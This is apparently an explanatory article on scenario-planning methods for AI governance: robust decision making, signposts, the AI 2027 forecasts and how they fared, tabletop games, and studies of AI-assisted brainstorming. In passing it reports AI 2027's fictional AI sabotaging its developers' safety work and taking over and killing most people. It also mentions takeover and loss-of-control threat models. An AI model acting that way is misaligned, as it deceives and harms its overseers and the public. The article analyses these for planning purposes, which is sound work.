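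As a simple example, the group describes how Anthropic considers three levels of difficulty for making AI safe. The company wants to develop better techniques for making AI systems safe and better tests of whether they are. Both are useful if safety is easy or moderately hard. If it is practically impossible, the techniques will fail, but the tests could help convince other people of the danger. This combination looks robust, as long as people act when the tests show that a system is unsafe.

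Larger exercises soon become hard to manage. Hua and Belfield studied whether EU competition law would remain enforceable as AI develops, using five factors that allow 486 combinations. They judged the law against each factor separately instead of going through the combinations. Convergence Analysis points out that this can miss effects that appear only when factors combine. For instance, people might generally prefer human-level AI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, but might prefer the earlier date if making it safe turned out to be easy.

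A 2026 proposal would apply robust decision making to AI governance. A software model would generate tens of thousands of futures, and think tanks would test their policies against them. The model might vary whether China blockades or invades Taiwan, whether Taiwan's chip factories survive, and whether the United States has stockpiled chips. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. If think tanks all used versions of one model, however, they would be more likely to overlook the same futures. At present they make different plans and overlook different things, so one of them may be ready when something unexpected happens.

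The hardest part would be specifying how policies affect outcomes. Water planners can measure rainfall and demand, but nobody has data on how much a licensing law changes the chance that people lose control of AI. The closest model that Convergence Analysis describes is a diagram by Clarke and colleagues of 26 factors that affect the probability of an existential catastrophe, each with its own set of smaller factors. Analysts can represent a policy as a change to one factor and trace its effects. Convergence Analysis considers the diagram fragile, because simple chains of cause and effect probably don't capture such a complex and unprecedented process. This is a serious objection to using the diagram to estimate risk, but it matters less if analysts run many versions with different connections to see which beliefs each policy depends on.

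### Stress tests, backcasting and signposts

Planners without a model can still test decisions against a finished set of scenarios. In a stress test, they check whether a plan would meet its goals in each scenario and look for changes that would help where it fails. The Government Office for Science designed its five AI scenarios for this purpose.

A plan for inspectors to check every large AI training run assumes that training a dangerous system requires a large data centre that they can find. In a scenario where small groups can train such systems on ordinary computers, the inspectors would miss most of them. Lempert and colleagues describe Assumption-Based Planning, a method by James Dewar, also of RAND, that suggests three responses to a weak assumption. Planners can try to keep it true, for example by controlling sales of specialised chips. They can hedge against its failure by paying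 for defences that work even if inspections don't. They can also choose signposts, observable events that show which scenario the world is moving towards. One signpost might be a small group matching a leading company's system with 1% of the computing power.

Passing a stress test against five scenarios is only weak evidence that a plan is robust. The modest pollution policy tested at RAND passed on every measure in all three recreated scenarios but failed in many of the futures near them. Planners can make the test harder by changing one or two assumptions in each scenario to see how soon the plan fails.

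In backcasting, planners describe a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. If the goal is an enforceable treaty on AI training by 2035, governments need a way to detect violations before then, and before that they need to know where the chips are. A law requiring chip makers to report their sales might therefore have to pass within a year or two.

Convergence Analysis works with "theories of victory", descriptions of how the world might avoid an existential catastrophe. It thinks they may be more useful than descriptions of disasters, because it is easier to design a strategy to reach one outcome than to avoid many. A theory of victory should be plausible, guide action, and describe a future in which the yearly risk keeps falling instead of just staying low. The weakness of backcasting is that a plan that leads to one good future may depend on everything going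 right, so planners should also stress-test it. The treaty plan, for instance, needs a fallback in case a major power refuses to sign.

Signposts are most useful when planners have decided in advance what to do when they see one. Safety Valve worked this way, because costs above 1% of GDP triggered a looser target. A good signpost appears early enough to leave time for a response, and rarely appears when there is no danger. These requirements conflict, because early signs tend to be ambiguous. Suppose a dangerous future has a 10% probability, and a signpost would appear in 90% of dangerous futures and 20% of safe ones. After seeing it, planners should put the probability of danger at

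(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 33%

Two out of three alarms would be false, so the first response should be cheap and easy to reverse, such as extra testing. A government could save expensive measures for a second, clearer signpost. With AI, though, there may not be time to wait for one, because companies and governments have reasons to keep their most advanced systems secret, and outsiders may learn of an advance only when they already need to act. If passing a law takes a year and the warning comes three months before the law is needed, the government has to pass it before the warning and write it to take effect when the signpost appears.

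### Futures that the model cannot produce

A strategy that does well in thousands of futures may have been tested only against minor variations on a few ideas. The RAND team considered using International Futures, a much more detailed model that covers 162 countries, but decided against it partly because it assumes that markets will work well throughout the century. The model could not produce a future in which markets and institutions break down, so it could not show whether a policy would prevent such a breakdown. Similarly, if a model of AI futures assumed that AI systems always follow their owners' instructions, every policy would look robust against a loss of control.

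Wonderland also left out education, so the team could not test schooling as a policy or count it as a benefit. Lempert and colleagues suggest using several models based on competing theories. For AI, one model might assume that better systems will speed up progress by automating research, while another assumes that shortages of computing power or data will slow it down. A policy that does well in both models is more convincing than one that does well in even a million runs of a single model. Using two models still doesn't help with a possibility that neither group of modellers has thought of.

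People may also disagree about whether they want a robust strategy. Lempert and colleagues note that ambitious entrepreneurs may care most about the few futures in which they could gain enormously. An AI company behind its rivals might therefore prefer a gamble that a government would reject. If the government's plan relies on such companies being cautious, planners should include the companies' risk-taking among the uncertainties.

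The possibility of extinction makes it hard to choose strategies by minimising the largest regret. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that this rule can give too much weight to unlikely disasters, and with AI there may be an imaginable disaster for every strategy. Continuing to develop AI could lead to an extinction that stopping would have prevented, and stopping could lead to extinction through another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, that advanced AI would have prevented. If extinction has the same very low score in both cases, the two strategies have about the same largest regret, and planners can't use the rule to choose between them. They then have to ask again how likely each future is.

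## Detailed single scenarios and role-played futures

Unlike the RAND team that tested policies in thousands of futures, some planners follow one path in great detail and drop nearly every other future without listing it. To write at this level of detail, they have to decide who does what in each year and why, which makes gaps in their reasoning harder to hide.

### One year at a time

In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He noted that most authors choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it, but real events aren't heading for an ending. Several steps seemed implausible to him, but he kept them because he couldn't think of better ones. He expected real events to diverge quickly from his scenario.

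| Year in the scenario | Scenario | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022–2023 | Companies sell chatbots amid growing hype | OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | The US introduced sweeping controls in October 2022 |
| 2024 | Kamala Harris wins the US presidential election | Donald Trump won |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's Cicero reached a similar level in 2022 |
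| 2025 | Developers focus on letting models run longer before answering | "Reasoning" models did this from 2024 |
| 2026 | The internet splits into four territories, each with its own censorship and AI propaganda | No such split |

The scenario was more accurate about technology than about politics and society. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Alexander later worked with Kokotajlo, so he isn't a neutral judge, but few people in 2021 would have got this much right.

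Kokotajlo asked anyone who criticised the scenario with hindsight to produce an equally detailed one from 2021 that was more accurate. This is a fair standard, but hardly anyone else had written a scenario that detailed, so it is hard to tell how much of his success came from the method, his own judgement or luck. He had planned to continue the story past 2026, but OpenAI hired him a year later, which limited what he could publish.

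### How AI 2027 was made

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a research group, the AI Futures Project, to write the sequel. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2027 its systems can do almost all of the company's coding, and China steals the leading model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The systems then improve one another until they reach superintelligence at the end of the year. When researchers find signs that the AI is sabotaging their safety work, a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

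In the "race" ending, development continues. The AI gradually takes over the economy and the government, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer design, which works.

The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the next, and so on until it reached an ending. It then scrapped the result and started again. It also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people role-play the main actors, and on comments from more than 100 people.

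Always choosing the likeliest next step causes a problem, which Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explains in an interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something shocking happens. The likeliest version of every month has no shock, so a story written this way never contains one. But the chance of at least one shock in three years is

1 − 0.97^36 ≈ 67%

A story made only of likely steps has unrealistically few surprises. The authors tried to allow for this, but Lifland thinks they probably should have included more surprises.

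The forecasts that accompany the story support it to different degrees. The team made most of its forecast of computing power early and used the numbers in the story. It also listed hypotheses about what goals the AI would have and chose the most likely, which Lifland remembers giving perhaps 10% or 20%. The team later forecast when AI would automate coding and how fast it would improve afterwards. These later forecasts mostly explain the team's reasoning about dates already in the story, because moving the events by a year would have meant rewriting much of it. They therefore support 2027 less strongly than they would if the team had made them first.

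The authors finished the race ending first and considered it more likely. They added the other ending to show what success might look like and to avoid seeming too confident. They tried to write a good ending with a much longer slowdown, but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. Their failure to find any is useful to know, but it partly reflects earlier choices in the story, since by the time of the vote China has the stolen weights and is only a few months behind.

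The two endings add little breadth. They split late in 2027, after AI has already automated its own research, and both lead to a deal between the United States and China and a single shared AI. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a piece by Steven Veld on a different possibility, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*

### How AI 2027 has fared

The group published its first assessment in February 2026. Among the predictions for 2025 were:

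| Prediction | AI 2027 | Reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the story. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, this would take

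21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months

so it would run from about December 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and adjusted the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the story's speed. Some of the increase may come from the group's decision to stop counting older predictions, including its incorrect ones about coding scores for mid-2025. At 75% of the story's speed, AI would be able to fully automate coding in mid-2027.

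A single speed is meaningful only if the world is following roughly the same path as the story, and in many ways it seems to be. The story's section on early 2026 is called "Coding Automation", and programmers did adopt coding agents rapidly in those months. But in the next section, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI research into one national project, and by August the group had seen no sign of this. Describing such a miss as slow progress is misleading, because China may never merge its research this way.

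The group also made these assessments itself, and it admits that some of the statements it checked were already true when it published them. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had worked with the group before publication and expected coding automation to take longer because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, FutureSearch wrote that many of the predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. This judgment is better evidence than the group's own grades because FutureSearch had disagreed with the group.

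Bets are another way to check a scenario. The AI Futures Project accepted one from the researcher Jan Kulveit, who will pay $800 if AI 2027 proves at least as accurate as the 2021 scenario by April 2028, and receive $100 if it doesn't. He can expect to profit only if his chance of winning is above 89% (800/900).

### The argument over the date

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a confident prediction. At publication, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but thought AGI would probably come later. Both views are consistent if, say, 2027 has a 20% chance and the other 80% is spread thinly over the following decades. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), AI Futures Project complains that newspapers including the Guardian compared the old most likely year with a newer median, which made the change in its forecast look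 larger than it was.

The medians did move. The table shows when Kokotajlo and Lifland thought there would be a 50% chance of AI at least as good as top human experts at almost all mental work:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

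AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts earlier after progress in coding was faster than the authors had expected. In August they moved their forecasts slightly earlier again.

The most technical criticism concerns the model behind these dates. It started from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of how long a coding task (in human working time) AI can complete with a given reliability. This "time horizon" has been doubling every few months, and the authors think the doublings will get faster. If the first doubling takes d months, and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after

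d + dr + dr² + ... = d / (1 − r) months

With d = 4, this is 80 months if r is 0.95 and 40 months if r is 0.9. But over the first five doublings, the two curves differ by less than two months in total, so past data can barely distinguish between forecasts that end up more than three years apart. The group's model has the same problem, although it measures progress by computing power and better algorithms instead of months.

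Lifland accepts that the shape of the curve is very hard to set and says he relied partly on intuition. He argues that the doublings must speed up eventually, because an AI that beats the best humans at every task would succeed at tasks of any length. This argument seems right, but it doesn't show when the speed-up will matter. He originally gave accelerating doublings a 45% weight and now gives them 90%.

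A critic writing as titotal published a long attack on the original model. Lifland told AXRP that several of the objections were good and that the team had changed the model in response, but he thought titotal was too dismissive of the value of such work. The group also found an error in a graph it had shared.

By August 2026 the authors had added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates for when coding would be automated. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs to all three, and Lifland had seen the results of a simpler version of one method before he chose his inputs for that method.

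The forecast dates also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival will not count against them if a government slows AI down. This assumption makes the forecasts more useful for judging what a slowdown would change, though less useful for predicting what will happen.

### Testing a policy by writing its story

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes using detailed stories to test policies. Supporters of a policy try to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step they ask what happens next, and whether anyone in the story would gain by acting differently. Scenario scrutiny starts from the policy, whereas a stress test checks a policy against existing scenarios.

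The group found a weakness in its own plan this way while writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before AI can fully automate coding. A robust agreement would be much harder without a way to check that both sides were complying, and much of the technology for this didn't exist. The group added a crash programme to an earlier part of the story to develop that technology, and changed its priorities for what governments should do now.

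The result was *AI 2040: Plan A*, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the story as a recommendation, and Alexander calls it a "wish list" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

Whether a policy seems to work can depend on the scenario its supporters start from. The group argues that making AI companies legally liable for harm would do little in AI 2027, where OpenBrain has to choose between using an AI it doesn't trust and losing its lead to China. But it accepts that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could write a different scenario in which liability helps. The two sides can then at least argue about which scenario is more plausible.

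Passing the test is a minimum requirement, because a determined writer can probably find some story in which almost any policy works. The group suggests asking how far the writer had to depart from the future they really expect. It may be better to have someone who dislikes the policy write the story.

Asking who would gain by acting differently can also mislead. One reader objected that leaders often act out of ego or on a whim, so their interests are a poor guide to what they will do. The authors allow irrational behaviour as long as the story explains it. A reader of AI 2040 pointed out that the US government never takes over the AI companies in the scenario, though it would have strong political reasons to. An author following one path can easily overlook such a branch.

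### Letting players choose the path

In a role-played scenario, several players share these choices, each deciding for one government or company. No single author controls what everyone wants, so players look for moves that would spoil their rivals' plans. The AI Futures Project values its tabletop exercise for this reason.

Intelligence Rising is a longer-running game about the development of advanced AI, in which teams represent governments and AI companies. In each round they choose policies and research investments, and facilitators work out the consequences. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported in 2024 what facilitators had learned from 43 games over four years. Races between the teams repeatedly caused instability. Players often negotiated international agreements, but these tended to be fragile. Cybersecurity was important, and unexpected crises could change the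 course of a game. These are mainly facilitators' observations, so they are better evidence of what can happen in the game than of how often it happens.

RAND's Infinite Potential exercises each examine a single crisis instead of a path lasting years. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario as both an emergency for US security and a signpost on the way to transformative AI. Participants act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the group recommends a response. Girven, who works on the project, reports 52 runs in about a year, each using one of nine scenarios.

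The published findings mostly concern what the government would need before such a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports three priorities from its exercises, which are rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists proposals for monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities, biological surveillance and early warning, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work.

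In both exercises, participants wanted to know sooner what was happening. That is sensible, but the format encourages it, since people who have to advise on a sudden crisis nearly always want more information. The exercises also can't show whether the proposed systems would work.

Repeated games are most useful for learning what players assume. If teams keep racing even when the rules make cooperation more rewarding, they probably expect their rivals to cheat. Organisers can test this by changing one thing at a time, such as who plays. If officials, engineers and students all end up racing, the rules may be responsible, but if only the officials do, their beliefs are a more likely explanation.

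The frequency of an outcome in a game is not its probability in the world. The designers choose the starting point, the roles and the available moves, and the facilitators decide what works. Players also know that they are in a game about dangerous AI, and losing a game costs them much less than losing a real conflict would. More runs don't fix this. If 52 runs are spread evenly over nine scenarios, each has about six. An outcome with a 39% chance of occurring in any run would still fail to appear in all six about 5% of the time:

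0.61^6 ≈ 5%

With 43 runs of the same game, the organisers would have a 95% chance of seeing any given outcome that occurs in at least 7% of runs. They would learn much more about the game, but little about the future if its rules were unrealistic.

### One detailed path or several rough ones

Detail is most valuable when it exposes a missing step, as it did with the technology for checking a treaty. A short scenario can state that the United States and China agree to a pause without explaining how compliance would be checked. But a detailed scenario is very unlikely to happen exactly as written, because so many separate details would have to be right.

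Readers of a story also can't easily tell its firm predictions from its guesses. The AI Futures Project notes that it would be awkward to write in the middle of a narrative that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability". It put such information in footnotes and supplements, but many people still remembered only the year. Lifland told AXRP that this happened more than the authors had expected. Writers can also become attached to the path they describe, which the group calls perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario.

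The group's answer is to write many scenarios with different starting points and branches. This is a good idea, but scenarios as detailed as the group prefers take a long time to write. AI 2027 took more than a year, and AI 2040 took most of the group's time for another year. The group hoped others would help and offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

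Shorter stories would take less work. The group says that even a one-page scenario is better than nothing when testing a policy. Planners could start with a broad set, such as the five futures from the Centre for Future Generations, and write a page on how their policy would work in each. They could then do the months of detailed work only for the one or two futures where they can't explain what happens next.

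## Futures that the lists leave out

Writing a story in detail can expose a missing step, but only in a future that somebody has already thought of. All methods for building scenarios start from something people supply, such as questions, influences or possible actions. Planners cannot prove that a list of futures is complete, because they have no full set of possible futures to compare it with.

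A computer can prove that Polyscene's list of outcomes is complete relative to its rules and its limit on events, but the rules can leave things out, as the Panama Canal rules left out the railway. Abdelwahed and colleagues partly guarded against this in their test on wars by making sure that each of the 20 top-level types in an existing classification of news events had at least one action. They had no such classification for shipping, so they took the types of action from five sources and worked out the conditions and effects themselves. An existing classification reminds people of what has happened before, but it helps much less with events that have no precedent.

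### Three ways to lose a future

Sometimes a dimension lacks a value. In the earlier example with 12 configurations, the most capable systems belong to one company, several companies or governments. If anyone can download such systems, none of these values fits. Adding a fourth value raises the number of configurations to 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 and leaves the original 12 unchanged. Planners will probably notice a missing value eventually, because something will happen that fits none of the configurations they listed.

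A missing dimension is harder to notice, because as long as the values of the listed dimensions are complete, whatever happens will still match exactly one of the 12 configurations. If nobody asked whether Taiwan's chip factories keep running, for example, each configuration covers two different futures, one with the factories and one without, and the full list would have 24 entries. With m missing yes/no questions, each entry covers 2^m futures, so five missing questions would mean 32 futures per entry.

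A missing dimension can mislead planners when they use the list to test policies. In one configuration, a policy might score 9 out of 10 if the factories keep running and 1 if they stop. Whoever tests the policy will imagine one of these futures, probably without noticing that they have chosen, and may write down 9. A missing dimension can also lead planners to remove possible futures, as may have happened in the small cross-impact example, which had no dimension for commercial demand.

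Planners also leave out some futures they have thought of, for convenience. GO-Science left out largely benign futures, and the Centre for Future Generations left out 126 combinations it considered less relevant. These omissions are the easiest to repair, because anyone can restore the missing futures if planners publish what they removed.

### What "something else" can do

Philosophers call it "unawareness" when a possibility has not occurred to someone at all. In ordinary uncertainty, by contrast, people have the possibilities in mind but don't know which is true. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss how to reason under unawareness in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). Awareness can grow by refinement, which splits a possibility someone already had in mind, or by expansion, which adds one outside the old set. Discovering a missing dimension is a refinement, and discovering a missing value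 is an expansion.

As a precaution, planners can add a catch-all category, "something else", to the list, so that the probabilities add up to 100% without implying that the named futures are the only ones. Suppose they give an AI treaty 54%, an arms race 36% and something else 10%. If they later think of a third future and give it 4%, they can take that 4% from the catch-all and leave the other two probabilities unchanged.

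The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule of this kind, in which learning of a new possibility does not change the relative probabilities of the old ones (here 3 to 2). Steele and Stefánsson argue that rationality doesn't require this in general, because a new idea can also affect how likely the old possibilities are. If the planners learn of a treaty verification method they had never thought of, they should probably consider a treaty more likely relative to an arms race than before.

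A catch-all does nothing about missing dimensions, because the futures they hide are inside the named ones. It is also hard to justify 10%, or any other figure. To update the probability of a named future, planners ask how likely the evidence would be if that future were on its way. "Something else" is too vague to answer this. Suppose they see an event that had a 10% chance of happening under either a treaty or an arms race, and an unknown chance q under something else. The catch-all's new probability is

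0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9 × 0.1)

which is 0% if q is 0 and 53% if q is 1. Planners could use past surprises as a guide. If the decisive development was on nobody's list in one out of five earlier exercises, 20% would be a reasonable starting point. Few exercises about advanced AI are old enough to count, though.

Giving the catch-all a value is even harder, since it mixes unimagined disasters with unimagined benefits, and nobody can calculate a strategy's regret in it. The possibility of unlisted futures is still a good reason to keep money in reserve and prefer reversible decisions, but it is almost no help in choosing between, say, licensing AI companies and making them liable for harm.

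### Writing disasters and pricing them

Another response is to keep searching for possibilities that nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent process in which one group writes stories about AI catastrophes and another estimates how likely and costly they are. The process is meant to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst that has already happened.

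Their inspiration is an exercise for American insurers that cover terrorism. It asks them to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, and specifies the street corner, the time and the wind. No such attack has ever happened. The version for AI would work in rounds:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, preferably one that includes a point where someone could have prevented it.
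2. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. They also update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates, publishes the story and the new total, and starts again.

The mathematical model divides catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those known to God alone. Each round moves one from the last group into the imagined group. If a catastrophe of type k happens λk times a year on average and costs ξk each time, the estimated yearly loss is

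L = Σ λk ξk

over all the observed and imagined types. Someone who writes no scenarios still notices each imagined type with some probability πk. On average, their estimate is too low by

Σ (1 − πk) λk ξk

over the imagined types. Suppose observed catastrophes cost $2 billion a year on average. The scenario writers then think of one with a 1% yearly chance of costing $100 billion and another with a 0.1% chance of costing $1 trillion. Each adds $1 billion, so the estimate doubles to $4 billion. An analyst with a 30% chance of noticing each of these would arrive at $2.6 billion on average.

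In this model, adding a new type of catastrophe can only raise the total, although the danger has not changed. An agency that runs more rounds will tend to publish a higher figure than one that stops early, even if they agree about everything they have both considered.

The conclusion that other analysts underestimate the risk follows largely from the assumptions. Carpenter and colleagues measure the shortfall against the scenario writers' estimate rather than the true risk. They also assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. Insurers can eventually correct their mistakes about house fires using claims data, but no such data exist for imagined disasters. The terrorism exercise is weak support because it mainly requires insurers to estimate losses, which is probably easier than estimating the probability of an unprecedented attack.

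The model also assumes that nobody forgets a scenario, that catastrophes don't cluster, and that the types don't overlap. If the agency counted ten versions of the same attack on a power grid as ten types, it could inflate that part of the total about tenfold. Carpenter and colleagues accept that real catastrophes may cluster, for example after attackers discover a new weakness, and think the model could allow for this.

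Separating the scenario writers from the underwriters is probably the best part of the proposal. A vivid story can make a disaster feel likely, but underwriters who didn't write it are freer to give it a probability close to zero. This works only if they don't share the writers' fears. If they do, an exaggerated estimate could lead a regulator to ban or delay AI without good reason. In the model, this is more likely in early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute the mistake.

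The agency should run another round if the expected benefit exceeds the cost of writing and pricing the story. But the benefit depends on how bad the next unimagined catastrophe will be, so the agency again has to put a value on "something else". Publishing the stories is also risky, because criminals might learn from them and an AI with harmful goals might choose an action that people had not prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private. They have no data on whether the process works, and say the best test would be to try it.

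### Can language models widen the set?

There is little direct evidence that a language model would find missing futures, even though it can write a hundred scenarios in minutes. Some studies measure only the quality of each text, as *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) does for military campaign plans. On 127 test cases, a specialised model's plans scored 8.42 on average, compared with 7.89 for plans by human experts and 6.73 for GPT-4's. These scores suggest that the plans are useful, but they don't measure variety, since a hundred nearly identical plans could each score 8.42.

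Forecasting can miss futures too, because forecasters answer questions that someone else has chosen. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) reports research in which help from a language model made people's forecasts 23% more accurate without making them less varied, but this doesn't show that a model can find the questions everyone forgot.

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, measured variety directly, but for metaphors instead of scenarios. They asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Some people worked without AI, and some saw five suggestions from GPT-4o before they wrote. Others had to think of their own metaphor, and the AI only helped them explain it. A program then measured how similar each metaphor was in meaning to the average of the others,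 so lower numbers mean more variety:

| Condition | Native English speakers | Other writers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helps only with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI suggestions made the metaphors more alike, while help with the explanations made little difference to their variety. The suggestions also raised individual writers' average ratings from independent judges. Each person in a planning workshop may therefore have a good reason to accept the AI's ideas, even if the group ends up with a narrower set.

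Dong and Yakura then had three language models imitate each writer, using details such as age, education and native language. Every simulated set was less varied than every human set. The most varied simulated set, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had about 75% of the variety of the set from people working without AI. Making the models' output more random increased variety only up to a limit. GPT-4o mini exceeded that limit, but about 14% of its words were then gibberish.

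This is fairly good evidence that these models repeated familiar ideas more than people did. But short metaphors are very different from scenarios, and better models are now available. Using models from several companies may not solve the problem, since Dong and Yakura cite research showing that different models give very similar answers to open-ended questions.

Planners want the longest useful list that people and a model can produce together, so one new dimension from the model is worth having even if its other 99 suggestions are repeats. The main danger is that the model's suggestions will replace ideas people would have had themselves. Planners can avoid this by finishing their own list before they ask the model what is missing.

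Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) studied a task closer to scenario planning in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. In ten workshops, 54 people listed the benefits and risks of an AI system and ways to reduce the risks. The system was either a companion chatbot or a tool for allocating kidney transplants. Half of the teams had an AI assistant.

| Ideas listed | With AI | Without AI |
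| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot: benefits | 68 | 29 |
| Chatbot: risks | 96 | 80 |
| Chatbot: ways to reduce risks | 78 | 54 |
| Kidney tool: all ideas | 138 | 98 |

For the chatbot, teams with AI listed 48% more ideas in total but only 20% more risks. (For the kidney tool, the paper reports an increase of 22%, but its own counts give 41%.) Expert raters judged the AI-assisted teams' chatbot ideas more plausible but hardly more novel. The human-written risks were more about society as a whole and the long term, while the AI's were mostly about the abilities of the model itself. A scenario set most needs society-wide and long-term risks, so the extra ideas may not fill its most important gaps.

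The chatbot comparison involves only three teams with AI and three without, and the kidney comparison only two of each, so one unusually productive team could explain much of the difference. Most participants preferred to think of their own ideas first, and fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. One participant told Govers and colleagues that, under time pressure, people became "less critical of what the tool said".

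Stories written by language models can also contradict themselves, which Abdelwahed and colleagues mention as a weakness of using them to draft scenarios. People could instead use a model to suggest actions that a program's rules lack, such as moving cargo by rail, and the program to work out which futures those actions allow. They would still need to check each suggestion, as people did when the technosphere study used a model.

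### Who writes the scenarios

Adding different people is another way to find missing futures. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked residents of the European Union to write short stories about how generative AI could harm the news in five years. After removing stories that were off-topic or seemed to be written by AI, they had 119, and found 50 specific harms in them:

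| Group | Stories | Harms raised | Harms no other group raised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News consumers | 35 | 33 | 11 |
| Content creators | 41 | 26 | 4 |
| Technology developers | 43 | 30 | 5 |

Only nine harms, including job losses and misinformation, came up in all three groups. If the study had included only the developers, it would have missed 20 of the 50 harms, such as addiction, damage to mental health and copyright problems. Without the developers, it would have missed the loss of control over AI. This matters for AI scenarios because the people planners consult are often specialists.

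The comparison probably exaggerates how differently the groups think. Kieslich and colleagues told each group to write about a main character from that group, which naturally led to different stories. Chance also plays a part. If 2% of all developers would mention a particular harm, a sample of 43 would still miss it 42% of the time:

0.98^43 ≈ 42%

A larger sample of developers would also have found more harms, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from mixing the groups.

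Dong and Yakura's experiment gives somewhat better evidence that a mixed group helps. Without AI, non-native English speakers wrote a more varied set of metaphors than native speakers, and the judges found no clear difference in quality. When AI was available, the most varied sets came from people who used it in their own language and translated the result into English. These people chose which language to use, so the language may not be the cause. Still, the organisers of an international workshop could easily let people write in their own language first.

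Planners can also use two groups to estimate how much both have missed. Biologists use a similar method to count animals, by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If two groups list a and b items, and c items are on both lists, the estimated total is

a × b / c

The developers and news consumers had 17 harms in common, which gives an estimated total of 30 × 33 / 17 ≈ 58, eight more than all three groups found together. The content creators and developers also had 17 in common, but their lists give an estimate of only 46, fewer than the 50 already known. The content creators and news consumers had 14 in common, which gives an estimate of 61.

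The method assumes that the groups think independently and that every harm is equally easy to think of. In practice, some harms are obvious to everyone, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A harm that neither group could have imagined doesn't affect the calculation.

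## Evidence on whether scenario planning works

Finding more futures is useful only if it helps people make better plans, and researchers know little about whether it does. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, cite a count of 23 ways to build scenarios and note that researchers have tested few of them. Frith and Tapinos (2020) complain that most authors explain how to run a scenario exercise and assert that it helps, but rarely show which steps lead to which benefits.

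Some management scholars distrust experiments on strategy, because a laboratory removes the complexity that real organisations face. Derbyshire and colleagues accept that the world is complex but still want more experiments, partly because researchers can test the same idea in different settings instead of repeating one artificial task.

### How detail makes a future seem likelier

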